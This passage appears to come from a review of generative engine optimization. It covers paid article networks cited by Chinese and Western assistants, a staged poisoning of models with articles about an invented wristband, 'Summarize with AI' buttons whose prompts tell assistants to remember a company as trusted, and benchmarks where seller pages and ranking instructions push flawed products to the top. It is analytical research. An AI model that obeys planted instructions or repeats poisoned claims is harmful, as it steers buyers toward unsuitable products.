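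The table gives these shares for each assistant. The last two columns come from another test, with 14 different questions, and show how often answers named a client and how often they named a leading brand in the same category.

| Assistant | Strict | Extended | Broad | Client named | Leading brand named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18% | 22% | 38% | 46% | 76% |
| Metaso | 5% | 8% | 25% | – | – |
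| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% | 64% | 79% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% | 43% | 62% |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 0% | 2% | 15% | 38% | 67% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 7% | 15% | 74% | 64% |
| Google AI Mode | 0% | 5% | 13% | 57% | 62% |
| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 3% | 13% | 59% | 71% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% | 36% | 64% |

Tang and colleagues conclude that every assistant cites pages attributable to the network. For ChatGPT, this is true only under the broad definition, so all the attributed pages it cites could be genuine coverage. They also accessed ChatGPT through a programming interface that used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, and current versions might behave differently.

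Most of the strict matches came from one assistant, Wenxin, which the table implies cited about 60 of the roughly 70 pages by network accounts. Wenxin took 27% of its citations from Baijiahao, which has the same owner. Among the accounts that had promoted the clients in this test, 21% of those on Baijiahao were cited by at least one assistant, compared with 1% of those on Bilibili. No assistant cited 360kuai. A paid article's chance of being cited therefore seems to depend heavily on whether the assistant already searches the platform where it appears.

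The 14 clients in the naming test had all bought placements steadily over the previous year. Eight assistants each answered one question about each client's category three times. The answers named the client 52% of the time and the leading brand 68% of the time. With only 14 questions, this difference could be due to chance, as the 95% interval runs from 37 percentage points behind the leading brand to 7 points ahead.

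Results also varied widely between categories. In five categories, including exam preparation and home storage devices, the client appeared in at least 79% of answers. In four others, including cat food and air conditioners, it appeared in at most 17%. Clients did slightly better in categories with a dominant brand than in those without one, but the difference could easily be chance.

The number of placements did not explain the differences among the 14 clients either, as those that published more were not named more often. The researchers checked this with 40 other clients on three assistants and found a correlation of almost exactly zero. But all of these clients had bought some placements, so the test could not show whether a handful of articles is enough to get a brand mentioned, with further articles adding little.

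Placements did not keep bad news out of answers in the one good test of this. When the researchers asked whether a stock-advisory firm was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned that a regulator had penalized it. A fifth of the answers cited a network article defending the firm. This result resembles Bailyn's difficulty with the client from China, and suggests that placements can add a claim to an answer more easily than they can remove a well-documented fact.

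Agencies use the same method to sell their own services. When the assistants were asked to recommend a GEO agency, 21 of their 25 answers included at least one that the network promotes.

### From a bicycle ranking to an answer

One client is a bicycle brand that Tang and colleagues do not name. Between June 2024 and September 2026, 188 accounts published 1,185 placements about it. Many of them described the road bike market as "one king and four queens", with the client as king. On Bilibili alone, this phrase appears in the titles of 254 articles from 107 accounts.

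A network account on Baijiahao published an article with this ranking. An article on PCauto gives the same ranking and shares a 2,630-character passage with the Baijiahao article. The researchers had not searched PCauto for network accounts. When they asked Wenxin to rank road bike brands, it repeated the ranking in two of three answers. One answer cited both articles, and the other cited only the PCauto article. A buyer who checked the sources would have found that they supported the answer, and in one case that two websites agreed.

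Gemini repeated the claim too, citing a network article on Bilibili. But Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion. So an assistant can retrieve a claim without presenting it as fact, although one example does not show how often this happens.

The shared passage shows that the text on one site came from the other or from a common source, but not who copied whom or which article Wenxin relied on.

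### Why the naming rates do not measure an effect

Tang and colleagues did not ask the assistants about these brands before the campaigns began, so nobody knows how often the answers would have named them anyway. The 52% figure therefore does not mean that placements produced half of the mentions. Some clients also had genuine press coverage, which may explain some of the mentions. The leading brands can't serve as a baseline because they are different, better-known companies.

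On the nine questions about product categories, answers named the client 59% of the time when at least one cited page mentioned it, and 15% of the time otherwise. The cited pages may have led assistants to name the client, but assistants often search for brands from their training data, and well-known brands would appear on more pages and in more answers anyway.

In a proper experiment, researchers would randomly choose which brands receive placements and question the assistants before and after. A cheaper test would use invented products. The assistants would have no other source of information about these products, so any recommendation for one must come from the planted text.

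### An invented champion and an invented wristband

In the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain described publishing a page on his own website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first and cited a South Dakota contest that never took place. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking. He also wrote about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. When the interviewer searched Google for them during the conversation, an AI Overview described two officers Germain had made up.

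Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that Google's search data for the hot-dog topic is a flat line. Germain's page had almost no competition, while a page about running shoes would compete with thousands of others.

Germain's test also became harder to repeat. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article naming herself the winner of a later contest, but the assistant she was trying to fool still named Germain. He thinks this was because several pages now mentioned his victory, including his BBC article, which said the claim was false. If he is right, a debunking article can help keep a false claim in circulation.

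A demonstration on Chinese television came closer to a real shopping question. The state broadcaster CCTV devotes an evening in March each year to exposing companies that cheat consumers. For the 2026 programme, an industry insider invented a smart wristband called the Apollo-9, with "quantum entanglement sensing" among its features. He bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimization System on a shopping site, and it wrote more than ten promotional articles. CCTV's own account, reprinted in Huanqiu's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒*, gives the sequence of events:

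1. The program published two of the articles through accounts that the insider had prepared.
2. Two hours later, he asked an AI model about the Apollo-9 by name. The model described the invented features as real and recommended the wristband for older people. Its source was one of the new articles.
3. Over the next three days, the program published 11 more articles, made up of eight expert reviews, two industry rankings and one user review.
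4. He then asked for recommendations of smart health wristbands without naming a product. Two models recommended the Apollo-9 and put it near the top.

The last step is the most informative, because real wristbands were competing for the same answer. It shows that planted articles can cause a recommendation, but not how reliably, since CCTV did not name the models or say how many the insider had asked. He also didn't ask the general question when only two articles were out, so the test doesn't show whether he needed the other 11.

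China Media Project attributes the manipulation to hidden instructions, but CCTV describes ordinary articles with false content. A vendor or platform that filters for commands addressed to a model would not have found any in such articles.

Chinese technology companies played down the demonstration. ByteDance said its assistant, Doubao, was unaffected (Cheng, 2026, *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*). Alibaba said such techniques did not affect the core reasoning of its Qwen model. This may be true, but a model that reasons well can still give a bad answer if most of the pages it reads are false. The GEOHunter study could not check ByteDance's claim because it was run from the United States, and Doubao blocks access from outside mainland China.

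CCTV also interviewed the head of one agency, whom it called Wang. He said his company had served more than 200 clients in a year and could get a product into the top three on any platform. He also said clients have to keep buying articles because the models change every week. The GEOHunter results give little support to his claims about rankings and repeat buying. Answers named even the steady clients only about half the time, and clients with more placements did no better.

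Li, whose company runs the Liqing software, said every business wants its rivals to stop planting articles while it continues. He said agencies can also plant negative articles about competitors, and that the demand has created companies that only publish articles, for a few tens of yuan each. Such companies could be one reason so many unrelated brands share accounts in the GEOHunter data. If so, several agencies may be using the network that Tang and colleagues describe as one operation.

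The network changed its titles after the broadcast, but the number of accounts publishing placements each month did not fall. Explicit rankings fell from 50% of placements on Bilibili in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles that ask a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. The bicycle campaign kept publishing rankings until the end of August, then switched to other formats within days, around the time that China's internet regulator named GEO marketing as a form of data poisoning. Some of the new articles warned readers that rankings and AI answers are misleading, then presented the client's "real" position. The timing alone cannot show whether the network was trying to avoid attention or its clients had begun to buy something different.

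### Hidden prompts behind website buttons

A placement can influence an assistant only if the assistant finds it when the buyer asks. Some companies try to get around this by putting a message in the memory of the buyer's assistant. Microsoft (2026) found such messages behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI", which many websites now offer.

The button is a link that opens the reader's assistant with a request already filled in. The request includes what the reader expects, a summary of the page, but it also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future conversations. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot can save facts and preferences between conversations. If the assistant saves this instruction, it may favor the company weeks later, when the reader has forgotten the button and asks which supplier to use.

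Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one of them sold security products. Some prompts contained whole passages of advertising. Website owners need no technical skill to make the buttons because ready-made tools create them.

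The text behind a button arrives as if the user had typed it, unlike an instruction injected into a web page. Microsoft's listed protections include separating users' instructions from outside content, but that alone would probably not catch such a prompt.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how often they changed a recommendation. It says the effect varies between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviors. Its example of a finance chief who signs a contract on biased advice is hypothetical. Microsoft sells security software, so it has some interest in presenting the threat as serious. Users can protect themselves fairly easily by checking where a button leads before clicking and deleting saved memories they don't recognize.

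### Whether optimization brings more visitors

Vendors ultimately want customers, and agencies often quote growth in visits. Bailyn says that, on average, 44% of his clients' referrals (visits through links on other sites or apps) now come from AI. That figure is hard to interpret without a comparison. According to figures from the analytics firm Similarweb in the same column, monthly visits through chatbot links roughly tripled in the year to September 2025, so a company that did nothing might also have seen a large increase.

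Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026), in *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth*, tried to separate the effect of optimization from this general growth. Both work for Glasp, whose website they studied. They looked at edits to Glasp's own pages, not at placements, but anyone measuring how placements affect visits would face the same problem.

In January 2026, Glasp began changing hundreds of thousands of pages that answer questions about YouTube videos. It turned titles into questions, rewrote the opening summaries as short, complete answers, and merged duplicate addresses. It also created pages at addresses that AI crawlers had requested but that did not exist. The rest of the site was unchanged and served as the comparison.

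Visits from ChatGPT to the whole site grew 5.7 times between January and May. Visits to the optimized pages grew 6.1 times, and visits to the unoptimized pages grew 3.5 times. Dividing 6.1 by 3.5 gives a first estimate of the effect of optimization, about 1.75.

This estimate has a flaw, because the optimized pages had already been gaining on the others before January, by about 2.7% a week. Watanabe and Nakayashiki therefore fitted a model that allows for the earlier trend:

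ln(R) = a + b × week + c × after + d × after × (weeks since the change)

R is the number of visits to the optimized pages divided by the number of visits to the other pages. The variable "after" is 0 before the change and 1 from then on. The trend before January is b, the sudden jump is c, and any change in the trend is d. The estimate of c is 0.60, and e^0.60 = 1.82, so visits to the optimized pages rose by a factor of 1.82 relative to the others (95% confidence interval 1.31 to 2.54). The change in trend was not statistically significant.

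The researchers then tested whether the model would produce such jumps when nothing had happened. They pretended the change took place on various dates in the second half of 2025 and estimated c for each. About one in six of these dates gave a jump at least as large as the real one (p = 0.16). The largest was 0.65, slightly above the real jump. The researchers call their result suggestive, not conclusive, which seems fair.

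Their monthly figures are unstable. ChatGPT visits to the unoptimized pages fell by two thirds between July and December 2025 before they started to grow. Measured from December instead of January, visits to the optimized pages grew 19.5 times and visits to the others 4.6 times. An agency could truthfully advertise the growth from either month.

Some of the gain may also come from the new pages, which gave ChatGPT more to link to, and the study cannot separate this from the effect of the rewriting. Even without the optimization, ChatGPT's growth may have helped question-and-answer pages more than the comparison pages, which include long articles and user profiles. The optimization did not appear to hurt the site in ordinary search, where clicks fell by about 25% for the optimized pages and about 20% for the whole site. But Glasp had protected the pages that already received meaningful numbers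 of clicks from Google, so a company that rewrites everything could lose more.

As a better test, Watanabe and Nakayashiki suggest rewriting a random selection of the eligible pages and leaving the others alone. An agency could test placements similarly by choosing at random which of its clients' products to write about first.

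## What happens when competitors optimize too

Most GEO experiments edit one page and leave competing pages unchanged, so they measure what a vendor gains from being the only one to optimize. That gain is a poor predictor of results in a market where every vendor can buy the same advice.

The main reason is that the pages' shares of an answer add up to 100%, so one page can gain only what its rivals lose. If five pages share an answer and all of them add quotations, their average share is still 20%.

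As Martinez points out, one vendor's edit can change every rival's result in an assistant's answer, which breaks the no-interference assumption behind most experiments. That assumption holds in a drug trial, where one patient's pill doesn't change another patient's blood pressure. A test in which only one vendor optimizes can't show how much of the gain remains once rivals make the same edit, or how much a vendor loses by doing nothing while rivals optimize.

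### C-SEO Bench

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of vendors that optimize. C-SEO, short for conversational search engine optimization, is another name for GEO. The benchmark has 1,921 queries and about 16,000 documents, divided between two tasks. In product recommendation, a model reads about ten descriptions in no particular order and recommends the best five. The products are Amazon goods, Steam video games, and books. In question answering, the model answers from several documents and cites them. The questions come from real Google searches, news events and debate topics.

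The researchers measured how many places earlier the model cited a document after an edit. A gain of 1 could mean a move from third to second.

They tested eight of the nine styles from the original GEO experiment, leaving out keyword stuffing, and added two methods of their own. In "content improvement", a model rewrites the text to be more fluent, authoritative, persuasive and structured all at once. "LLM guidance" adds a short, structured summary above the unchanged text.

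With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini writing the answers, only 3 of 54 combinations of method and domain produced a statistically significant gain. (The results table lists ten methods, which would make 60 combinations, but it shows the same three significant gains.) LLM guidance gained 0.36 places in retail and 0.24 in video games, and content improvement gained 0.18 in retail. No method produced a significant gain in question answering. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, no method produced a significant gain in any domain, and all ten lowered the average position of retail products, by 0.29 to 0.82 places.

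The average changes are small, but some products moved more. LLM guidance, the best method, left 61.0% of retail products where they were, moved 26.2% up and moved 12.8% down.

Adding statistics, one of the best styles in the 2023 experiment, moved web pages down by more than half a place on both models. Puerto and colleagues attribute the conflict with the earlier results to the measure, since a model can devote more words to a page without citing it any earlier. That seems right, but the change of model probably explains some of the conflict too, because the same styles achieve less on most models newer than GPT-3.5. Puerto and colleagues also argue that the original position-adjusted figures support their own conclusion, which is hard to accept because most of the nine styles raised that measure.

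### A document's place in the context

Puerto and colleagues also moved documents to different places in the context without editing them. The table compares the average gain from placing a document first with the gain from the best rewriting method. The results are for GPT-4o-mini and exclude the debate questions.

| Domain | Queries | Best rewriting method | First place in the context |
|---|---|---|---|
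| Retail | 500 | 0.36 | 2.77 |
| Video games | 436 | 0.24 | 1.89 |
| Books | 249 | 0.14 | 1.60 |
| Web questions | 300 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| News | 294 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

First place also produced smaller but still significant gains on Haiku, of 1.61 places for retail and 0.31 for news. The researchers conclude that traditional SEO remains essential, because a page that ranks higher in search should also come earlier in the context.

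However, the researchers put the documents in first place by hand and did not test any SEO technique, so the experiment shows how valuable a top position is but not how easily a vendor can get one. A real campaign might only move a page from ninth to seventh, and an assistant may reorder its search results before the model reads them. In retail, documents put in fourth place gained only 0.06 places on average, and those put lower lost places. Competition also limits the gain, because only one vendor can be first in the context.

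### How gains change with the adoption rate

Puerto and colleagues increased the number of vendors optimizing at the same time from one in ten to all ten, using their two best methods on retail products and video games. The average gain per optimizing vendor shrank steadily as more vendors optimized, and approached zero when all ten did.

Much of this follows from measuring gains by rank. The average position in a list of ten is 5.5 whatever the vendors write, so they cannot all move up. Late adopters may still have reason to optimize. The researchers averaged only the adopters' gains, and compared each adopter with its position when nobody had optimized. For a vendor deciding whether to optimize, the relevant comparison is with its position if it stayed out while others optimized.

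Suppose each adopter gains an average of 0.04 places on every rival that has not optimized. A single adopter among ten vendors then gains 9 × 0.04 = 0.36 places, the same as the gain from LLM guidance in retail.

| Vendors optimizing | Average change for an adopter | Average change for a vendor that stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.36 | −0.04 |
| 5 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| 9 | +0.04 | −0.36 |
| 10 | 0 | – |

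The last vendor to join moves from −0.36 to 0, so it gains as much by joining as the first one did. All ten vendors have now paid for a rewrite, and none has a net gain. Real gains may not be this linear, but a falling average gain doesn't by itself mean the incentive to optimize is falling.

### Choosing edits in response to rivals

*Beyond the Vacuum* (Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that sellers who don't optimize lose visibility when their rivals do. The researchers, from the bank Capital One, used the GEO query set and optimized the text of anywhere from none to all four of the target's rivals. An unedited target's position-adjusted word count was 20.0% when no rival optimized and averaged 18.0% across all five levels of competition.

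Their main aim was to choose the target's edits in light of what its rivals had published. The system can combine any of fifteen strategies. Nine are the original GEO styles, and one is LLM guidance from C-SEO Bench. The other five are based on rules that AutoGEO learned:

- explain the main claims in more detail
- use lists and tables
- acknowledge other points of view
- cut unnecessary words
- add pros and cons

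Each strategy is either on or off, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations, far too many to try. The researchers searched them as follows:

1. They tried ten random combinations on the target page. For each one, a model rewrote the page once and the assistant answered the question five times.
2. They fitted a formula that predicts visibility from the strategies used.
3. They tested the combination that the formula rated highest, added the result to the data and fitted the formula again. They repeated this step up to 40 times.

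The formula is:

predicted visibility = b₀ + Σ bⱼxⱼ + Σ bⱼₖxⱼxₖ

Here xⱼ is 1 if the rewrite uses strategy j and 0 otherwise. The first sum adds the separate effect of each strategy. The second adds the effects of combining strategies that help or hinder each other, such as cutting words and explaining claims in more detail.

Running this search for every question would take a lot of computation, so the researchers used the results to train a small model to recommend a combination directly. From each search, they took the best combination and the most similar one that had done clearly worse. A larger model wrote reasons for choosing each, and the small model learned to prefer the better one. In use, the small model receives the question and all five pages, but not the number of rivals that have optimized.

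The table shows position-adjusted word count, in percent, when OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b wrote the answers.

| Method | No rivals optimizing | Average over zero to four rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited page | 20.0 | 18.0 |
| Quotations | 22.0 | 19.6 |
| AutoGEO | 27.2 | 24.8 |
| AgenticGEO | 28.0 | 25.2 |
| Competitor-aware system | 32.6 | 29.9 |

Every method scored lower when competitors also optimized. The competitor-aware system's score fell by 11.4% as the number of optimizing rivals rose from zero to four, the smallest decline of any method tested. Its lead over an unedited page shrank only from 12.6 points to 11.9, so it was still worth using.

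Sourirajan and colleagues conclude that watching competitors becomes more valuable as more of them optimize, but their evidence is weak. On gpt-oss-120b, their system's lead over AgenticGEO grew from 17% to 19% under competition, but on Llama 3.3 it narrowed slightly. They also didn't test the system without access to rivals' pages. Some of its advantage could come from combining strategies, or from the buyer's question, which its rewriting prompt includes but the single-strategy prompts don't.

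The rivals in this experiment optimized their pages but did not respond to the target's edits. Each used a random combination of strategies, quotations alone, or AutoGEO's rules. If all five vendors used the competitor-aware system, their average share would return to 20%, and the experiment cannot show which vendors would get more than that.

A vendor would also have to check what the system wrote. A language model scored how faithful each page was to its original, and the average was 8.3 out of 10 for unedited pages and 4.9 for the new system. The rewriting prompts forbade invented quotations and statistics. The score measures how far a page departs from the original, so it can't distinguish invented claims from true additions.

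### Attacks as a repeated game

When all vendors rewrite their text, their gains and losses before costs roughly cancel out. Nestaas and colleagues found that when several vendors inject instructions at once, they can all end up worse off. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, examined whether vendors who compete repeatedly could refrain from such attacks.

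His basic model has two vendors who sell interchangeable products and share a market worth 1 in each period. In every period, each vendor chooses whether to attack. An attack costs c and succeeds with probability p. If only one attack succeeds, the attacker takes the whole market. If both succeed, the vendors share a market worth only β, a number below 1, because the assistant's answers have become less useful. The possible payoffs are:

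- both hold back: R = 1/2
- one vendor attacks alone: T = p + (1 − p)/2 − c
- one vendor holds back while the other attacks: S = (1 − p)/2
- both attack: Q = βp²/2 + p(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 − c

If T > R > Q > S, the vendors face a prisoner's dilemma, and both would attack in a single round. When the game repeats, each can punish the other for attacking. In Hu's main case, both hold back until one attacks, and then both attack forever, a strategy called a grim trigger. Whether the threat works depends on the vendors' patience, measured by the discount factor δ, which is the value today of one dollar earned in the next period. A vendor with δ = 0.9 values that dollar at 90 cents.

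A vendor that always holds back earns R in every period, and these earnings are worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

If it attacks now, it earns T once and Q from then on, which is worth

T + δQ/(1 − δ)

Holding back is at least as good if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δQ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δQ, and rearranging gives the condition on patience:

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − Q) = (p − 2c)/(p + (1 − β)p²)

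The numerator T − R is what a vendor gains from a surprise attack. The denominator T − Q is how much its income falls once the rival attacks too.

### A worked example with two shops

Two shops sell the same coffee machine and together earn $10,000 a month from assistants' recommendations. An attack costs $1,000 a month and succeeds 60% of the time. If both attacks succeed, buyers trust the assistant less and the market is worth half as much. In the model's terms, c = 0.1, p = 0.6 and β = 0.5.

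| Situation | Expected monthly profit |
|---|---|
| The shop attacks alone (T) | $7,000 |
| Neither attacks (R) | $5,000 |
| Both attack (Q) | $3,100 |
| Only the other shop attacks (S) | $2,000 |

A shop holds back only if its discount factor δ is at least (7,000 − 5,000)/(7,000 − 3,100) ≈ 0.51. A patient shop with δ = 0.9 values permanent restraint at $50,000 and an attack at $34,900, so it holds back. With δ = 0.4, restraint is worth $8,333 and an attack $9,067, so the shop attacks.

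Most businesses value next month's dollar at more than 51 cents, so restraint looks easy in this example, but it is harder if attacks are cheap. Hu considers costs of $15, $50 and $450, based on what Pfrommer and colleagues spent on model use in their experiments. At $50 a month, the shops would need to value next month's dollar at 76 cents or more (a discount factor of 0.76) to hold back.

A milder punishment also makes restraint harder to sustain. Under tit-for-tat, a shop answers each attack with one of its own and stops if the other shop stops. Restraint then requires δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 1 − 2c/p, which is 0.67 at the original cost of $1,000.

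Hu finds, surprisingly, that a defence can make attacks more tempting by making them less likely to succeed. A lower success rate reduces the gain from the first attack, but it also reduces the damage to the market when both shops attack. The effect is tiny in this example, where cutting the success rate from 100% to 85% raises the minimum discount factor from 0.533 to 0.537. Cutting it to 50% lowers the minimum to 0.48.

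The same equation suggests that ordinary rewriting is harder to restrain than attacks, because neither shop loses much when both rewrite, and the threat of retaliation is therefore a weak deterrent. If optimization by both shops does not damage the market, β is 1 and the minimum becomes 1 − 2c/p, which is 0.98 for a rewrite that costs $50 a month and works 60% of the time.

### How well real vendors fit the model

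The model assumes that each vendor sees whether its rival attacked in the last period. Vendors can read each other's public pages, but may not know who paid for an article on another site. Hu accepts that they usually see only signals such as rankings, citations and visits, and describes perfect observation as the condition most favorable to restraint.

The model can also include a delay in detection. If an attack goes unnoticed for L months, the attacker earns T in each of those months and Q in each month after, and the condition becomes δᴸ ≥ (T − R)/(T − Q). In the coffee-machine example, a 12-month delay raises the minimum monthly discount factor from 0.51 to 0.95. Most established shops would still meet that minimum.

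False alarms may be a bigger problem. Assistants' answers vary so much between runs that a shop could lose recommendations for a month by chance and blame its rival. If this happened in 5% of months, a grim trigger would end restraint after 20 months on average, even if nobody had attacked.

Most markets also have more than two vendors. Suppose ten shops each earn $5,000 a month and nothing else changes. A lone attacker can now expect $31,000 instead of $7,000, because a successful attack takes nine rivals' customers.

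Hu extends his model to many vendors, but his payoff formula for when they all attack appears to contain a mistake. It gives each vendor a successful attacker's share even if its attack fails, and with two vendors it does not match his original formula. If only successful attackers share the market, the ten shops earn about $3,985 each when all of them attack, and the minimum discount factor is 0.96. The minimum is this high partly because Hu assumes that the market shrinks only if every attack succeeds. If two successful attacks are enough to halve the market, the minimum is 0.88, still much higher than for two shops.

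Newcomers are even harder to restrain. A new shop that assistants never recommend earns nothing while everyone holds back. If it could expect $3,100 a month from a market where everyone attacks, the threat of permanent attacks would not deter it. A shop that plans to close soon also has little reason to hold back. More generally, Hu finds that restraint depends on the vendor with the most to gain from attacking, which may be the one whose attacks are cheapest or most effective, or the one that is least patient.

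His estimates of success rates also call for caution, because he converts a product's average rank into a probability, while success in the model means winning every customer. A product that always comes second in a list of ten counts as 89% successful. Even if all the assumptions held, the condition on patience would show only that restraint is possible, because attacking is still the best response for each shop if it expects the other to attack.

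### What older theory predicts

Before assistants became common, researchers studied how publishers compete for search rankings. Oren Kurland and Moshe Tennenholtz of the Technion in Israel developed much of this work with colleagues, and they call it competitive search. *CSP* (2025), a paper on software for simulating such contests, describes the usual setup. Each publisher starts with a document and edits it in every round, then sees the new ranking and can read its rivals' documents.

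An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if no publisher can gain by changing its document while the others keep theirs the same. According to *Competitive Retrieval* (2024), an equilibrium always exists when publishers compete for a single query and know the ranking rule, and the rule has one ideal value, such as the best number of times to repeat a keyword. If publishers don't know the ideal value, the theory predicts that they will copy documents that ranked first in the past.

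Competing for several queries is harder. In the model in *On the Power of Strategic Corpus Enrichment in Content Creation Games* (2024), a publisher divides a fixed amount of attention among the queries and tries to come first for as many as possible. Suppose two shops sell running shoes, and buyers ask for cheap, light or durable ones. If one shop divides its page equally among the three, the other can win two queries by splitting its page between cheap and light. The first shop can then win two by giving 60% of its page to light and 40% to durable. Each shop can always win two queries by ignoring its rival's strongest subject and giving more space than its rival to the other two. There are only three queries to win, so the shops never reach a point where neither wants to change its page.

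Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, extended this theory to generated answers. They represent documents, the question and the answer as points in space. The answer is a weighted average of the retrieved documents and what the model already believes, so when a publisher edits its document to get closer to the answer, the answer moves too. Each publisher's payoff is:

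payoff = share of attribution − λ × distance from its original document

Here λ is the penalty for moving away from what the publisher wanted to write. The attribution shares always add up to 1, so the publishers' combined payoff is 1 minus the total penalty for their edits, and it is highest when nobody edits.

The outcome depends on how the assistant assigns attribution. If the document closest to the answer gets all of it, some contests have no stable outcome, and publishers could keep editing indefinitely. If attribution falls gradually with distance, the researchers cannot guarantee stability, but publishers usually stopped editing in their simulations. The researchers proved stability only for a narrow family of rules in which attribution changes linearly. Stable rules were sometimes considerably worse for users and publishers.

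These results depend on strong simplifications, such as treating a language model's answer as an average of documents. Some of the theory, including *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026), also assumes that publishers know the ranking function, but vendors don't know it.

### Whether experiments with language models agree

The prediction that publishers copy winners has held up fairly well. According to *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025), researchers have observed this copying in contests between people, between people and language-model agents, and between agents alone. The paper also reports that language-model rankers favour text written by language models, which gives vendors another reason to write similar text.

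Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, tested what repeated optimization does to a whole collection of documents. They took 20 queries from each domain of C-SEO Bench and ran 20 rounds:

1. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the documents for each query.
2. A statistical model compared the top 10% with the rest on 25 features, such as length and number of statistics, and picked the five features most closely linked to success or failure.
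3. GPT-5.4-mini rewrote about 29% of the other documents to bring those five features closer to the winners' average.

Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the documents for accuracy, completeness and usefulness before the first round and after every fifth round. Over the 20 rounds, the correlation between a document's quality rating and its resemblance to the winners fell in all six domains. It fell from 0.20 to 0.10 for web questions and from 0.11 to 0.06 for retail products. In three domains, the researchers also ran a version in which documents were rewritten to resemble randomly chosen targets, and the correlation fell much less or not at all. The decline therefore seems to come from optimizing for the ranking, not just from repeated rewriting.

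The documents' average quality hardly changed in several domains and rose in retail. Even at the start, resembling a winner was only weakly correlated with quality. The clearest loss was in answers to web questions, which after 20 rounds covered about 15 percentage points less of a checklist of relevant points.

The experiment offers little evidence that copying makes all pages alike. The similarity of documents competing for the same query changed only slightly, and in retail it fell. Winners also became easier to tell apart from other documents in every domain, though successful copying should have made this harder. But the simulated publishers in Gao and colleagues' experiment copied a few measurable features, not whole passages or arguments. They also didn't plan ahead or anticipate their rivals' moves, so real vendors might copy each other more closely.

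## What optimized text does to the buyer's choice

When optimized text moves a product up an assistant's ranking, the buyer is worse off only if that product suits them less well than the one it displaces. Most GEO experiments can't show whether this happens because they record only ranks or visibility. Even AutoGEO's scores for answer quality don't show it. Llama 2 recommended a $199 coffee machine to someone who wanted an affordable one, which was an obvious mismatch, but few experiments include such a clear case.

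To measure the loss, researchers need to know how well each product suits the buyer, regardless of what its seller writes. They can fix each product's true attributes, calculate its value to the buyer from those attributes, and then change only the seller's text. If the assistant then recommends products of lower value, the text must be the cause.

### How SafeGEO measures harm

In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for 600 shopping requests in six categories: headphones, office chairs, air purifiers, baby monitors, carry-on backpacks and AI transcription tools. They used ChatGPT's shopping research feature to find about 20 products per request, along with product pages, reviews and other sources. They then replaced the product and company names with invented ones, so a model could not rely on reputation.

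Each request combines requirements with preferences. For example, a buyer might need headphones within a budget, with at least 30 hours of battery life and the ability to connect to two devices at once, and prefer a pair that is comfortable on long flights. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 extracted these conditions and checked every product against the sources. The researchers then calculated a reference value:

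value = α × (share of requirements met) + (1 − α) × (preference score) − penalties

The weight α balances requirements against preferences, the preference score runs from 0 to 1, and the penalties cover problems such as conflicting evidence or safety concerns. Products that meet every requirement always rank above those that don't, and products within each group are ranked by value. Suppose α is 0.5 and there are no penalties. Headphones that meet all three requirements but score 0.6 on preferences have a value of 0.80. A very comfortable pair with a short battery life meets two of the three requirements and scores 1.0 on preferences, for a value of 0.83. The first pair still ranks higher because the second lacks the 30-hour battery life that the buyer said was essential.

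For each request, the researchers picked three targets at random from the products that were not among the best matches. Of the 1,800 targets, 97.4% failed at least one requirement. GPT-5.5 wrote a ten-line seller's page for each target, in an honest version that stated the flaw and in 22 manipulated versions. These used seven kinds of edit, alone or in combination:

- claim that the product meets a requirement it doesn't meet
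- leave out a limitation
- add praise that has little to do with the request, such as awards
- present the seller's page as an independent guide
- mention ratings or tests that don't support the claim
- make the product more prominent, for example with a "quick answer" or repeated search terms
- tell the model to rank the product first

Only one page changed at a time. The model read it along with 21 other documents, ranked the products and recommended three.

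### How often flawed products won

Eight of the 22 versions imitate pages that a seller might publish, such as a buyer's guide or a comparison note. The table gives the average results for these eight, with the honest page first and the manipulated page second.

| Model | Flawed target in the top three | First choice fails a requirement | A best match in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4% → 79.6% | 16.9% → 75.6% | 71.2% → 67.9% |
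| Qwen3.6 27B | 8.1% → 78.3% | 24.2% → 83.7% | 61.2% → 60.8% |
| Devstral Small 2 | 12.7% → 90.9% | 41.1% → 90.7% | 50.7% → 47.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.6% → 72.6% | 23.0% → 73.4% | – |

In one of the headphone tests, Gemma left the target headphones out of its top three and noted that their battery life was below 30 hours. After the seller's page was rewritten as an independent buyer's guide, Gemma ranked the same headphones first and gave no warning about the battery.

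The last column is more reassuring because a best match was in the top three almost as often as before. A buyer who compared all three recommendations could often still find a suitable product, but the first one would usually fail a requirement.

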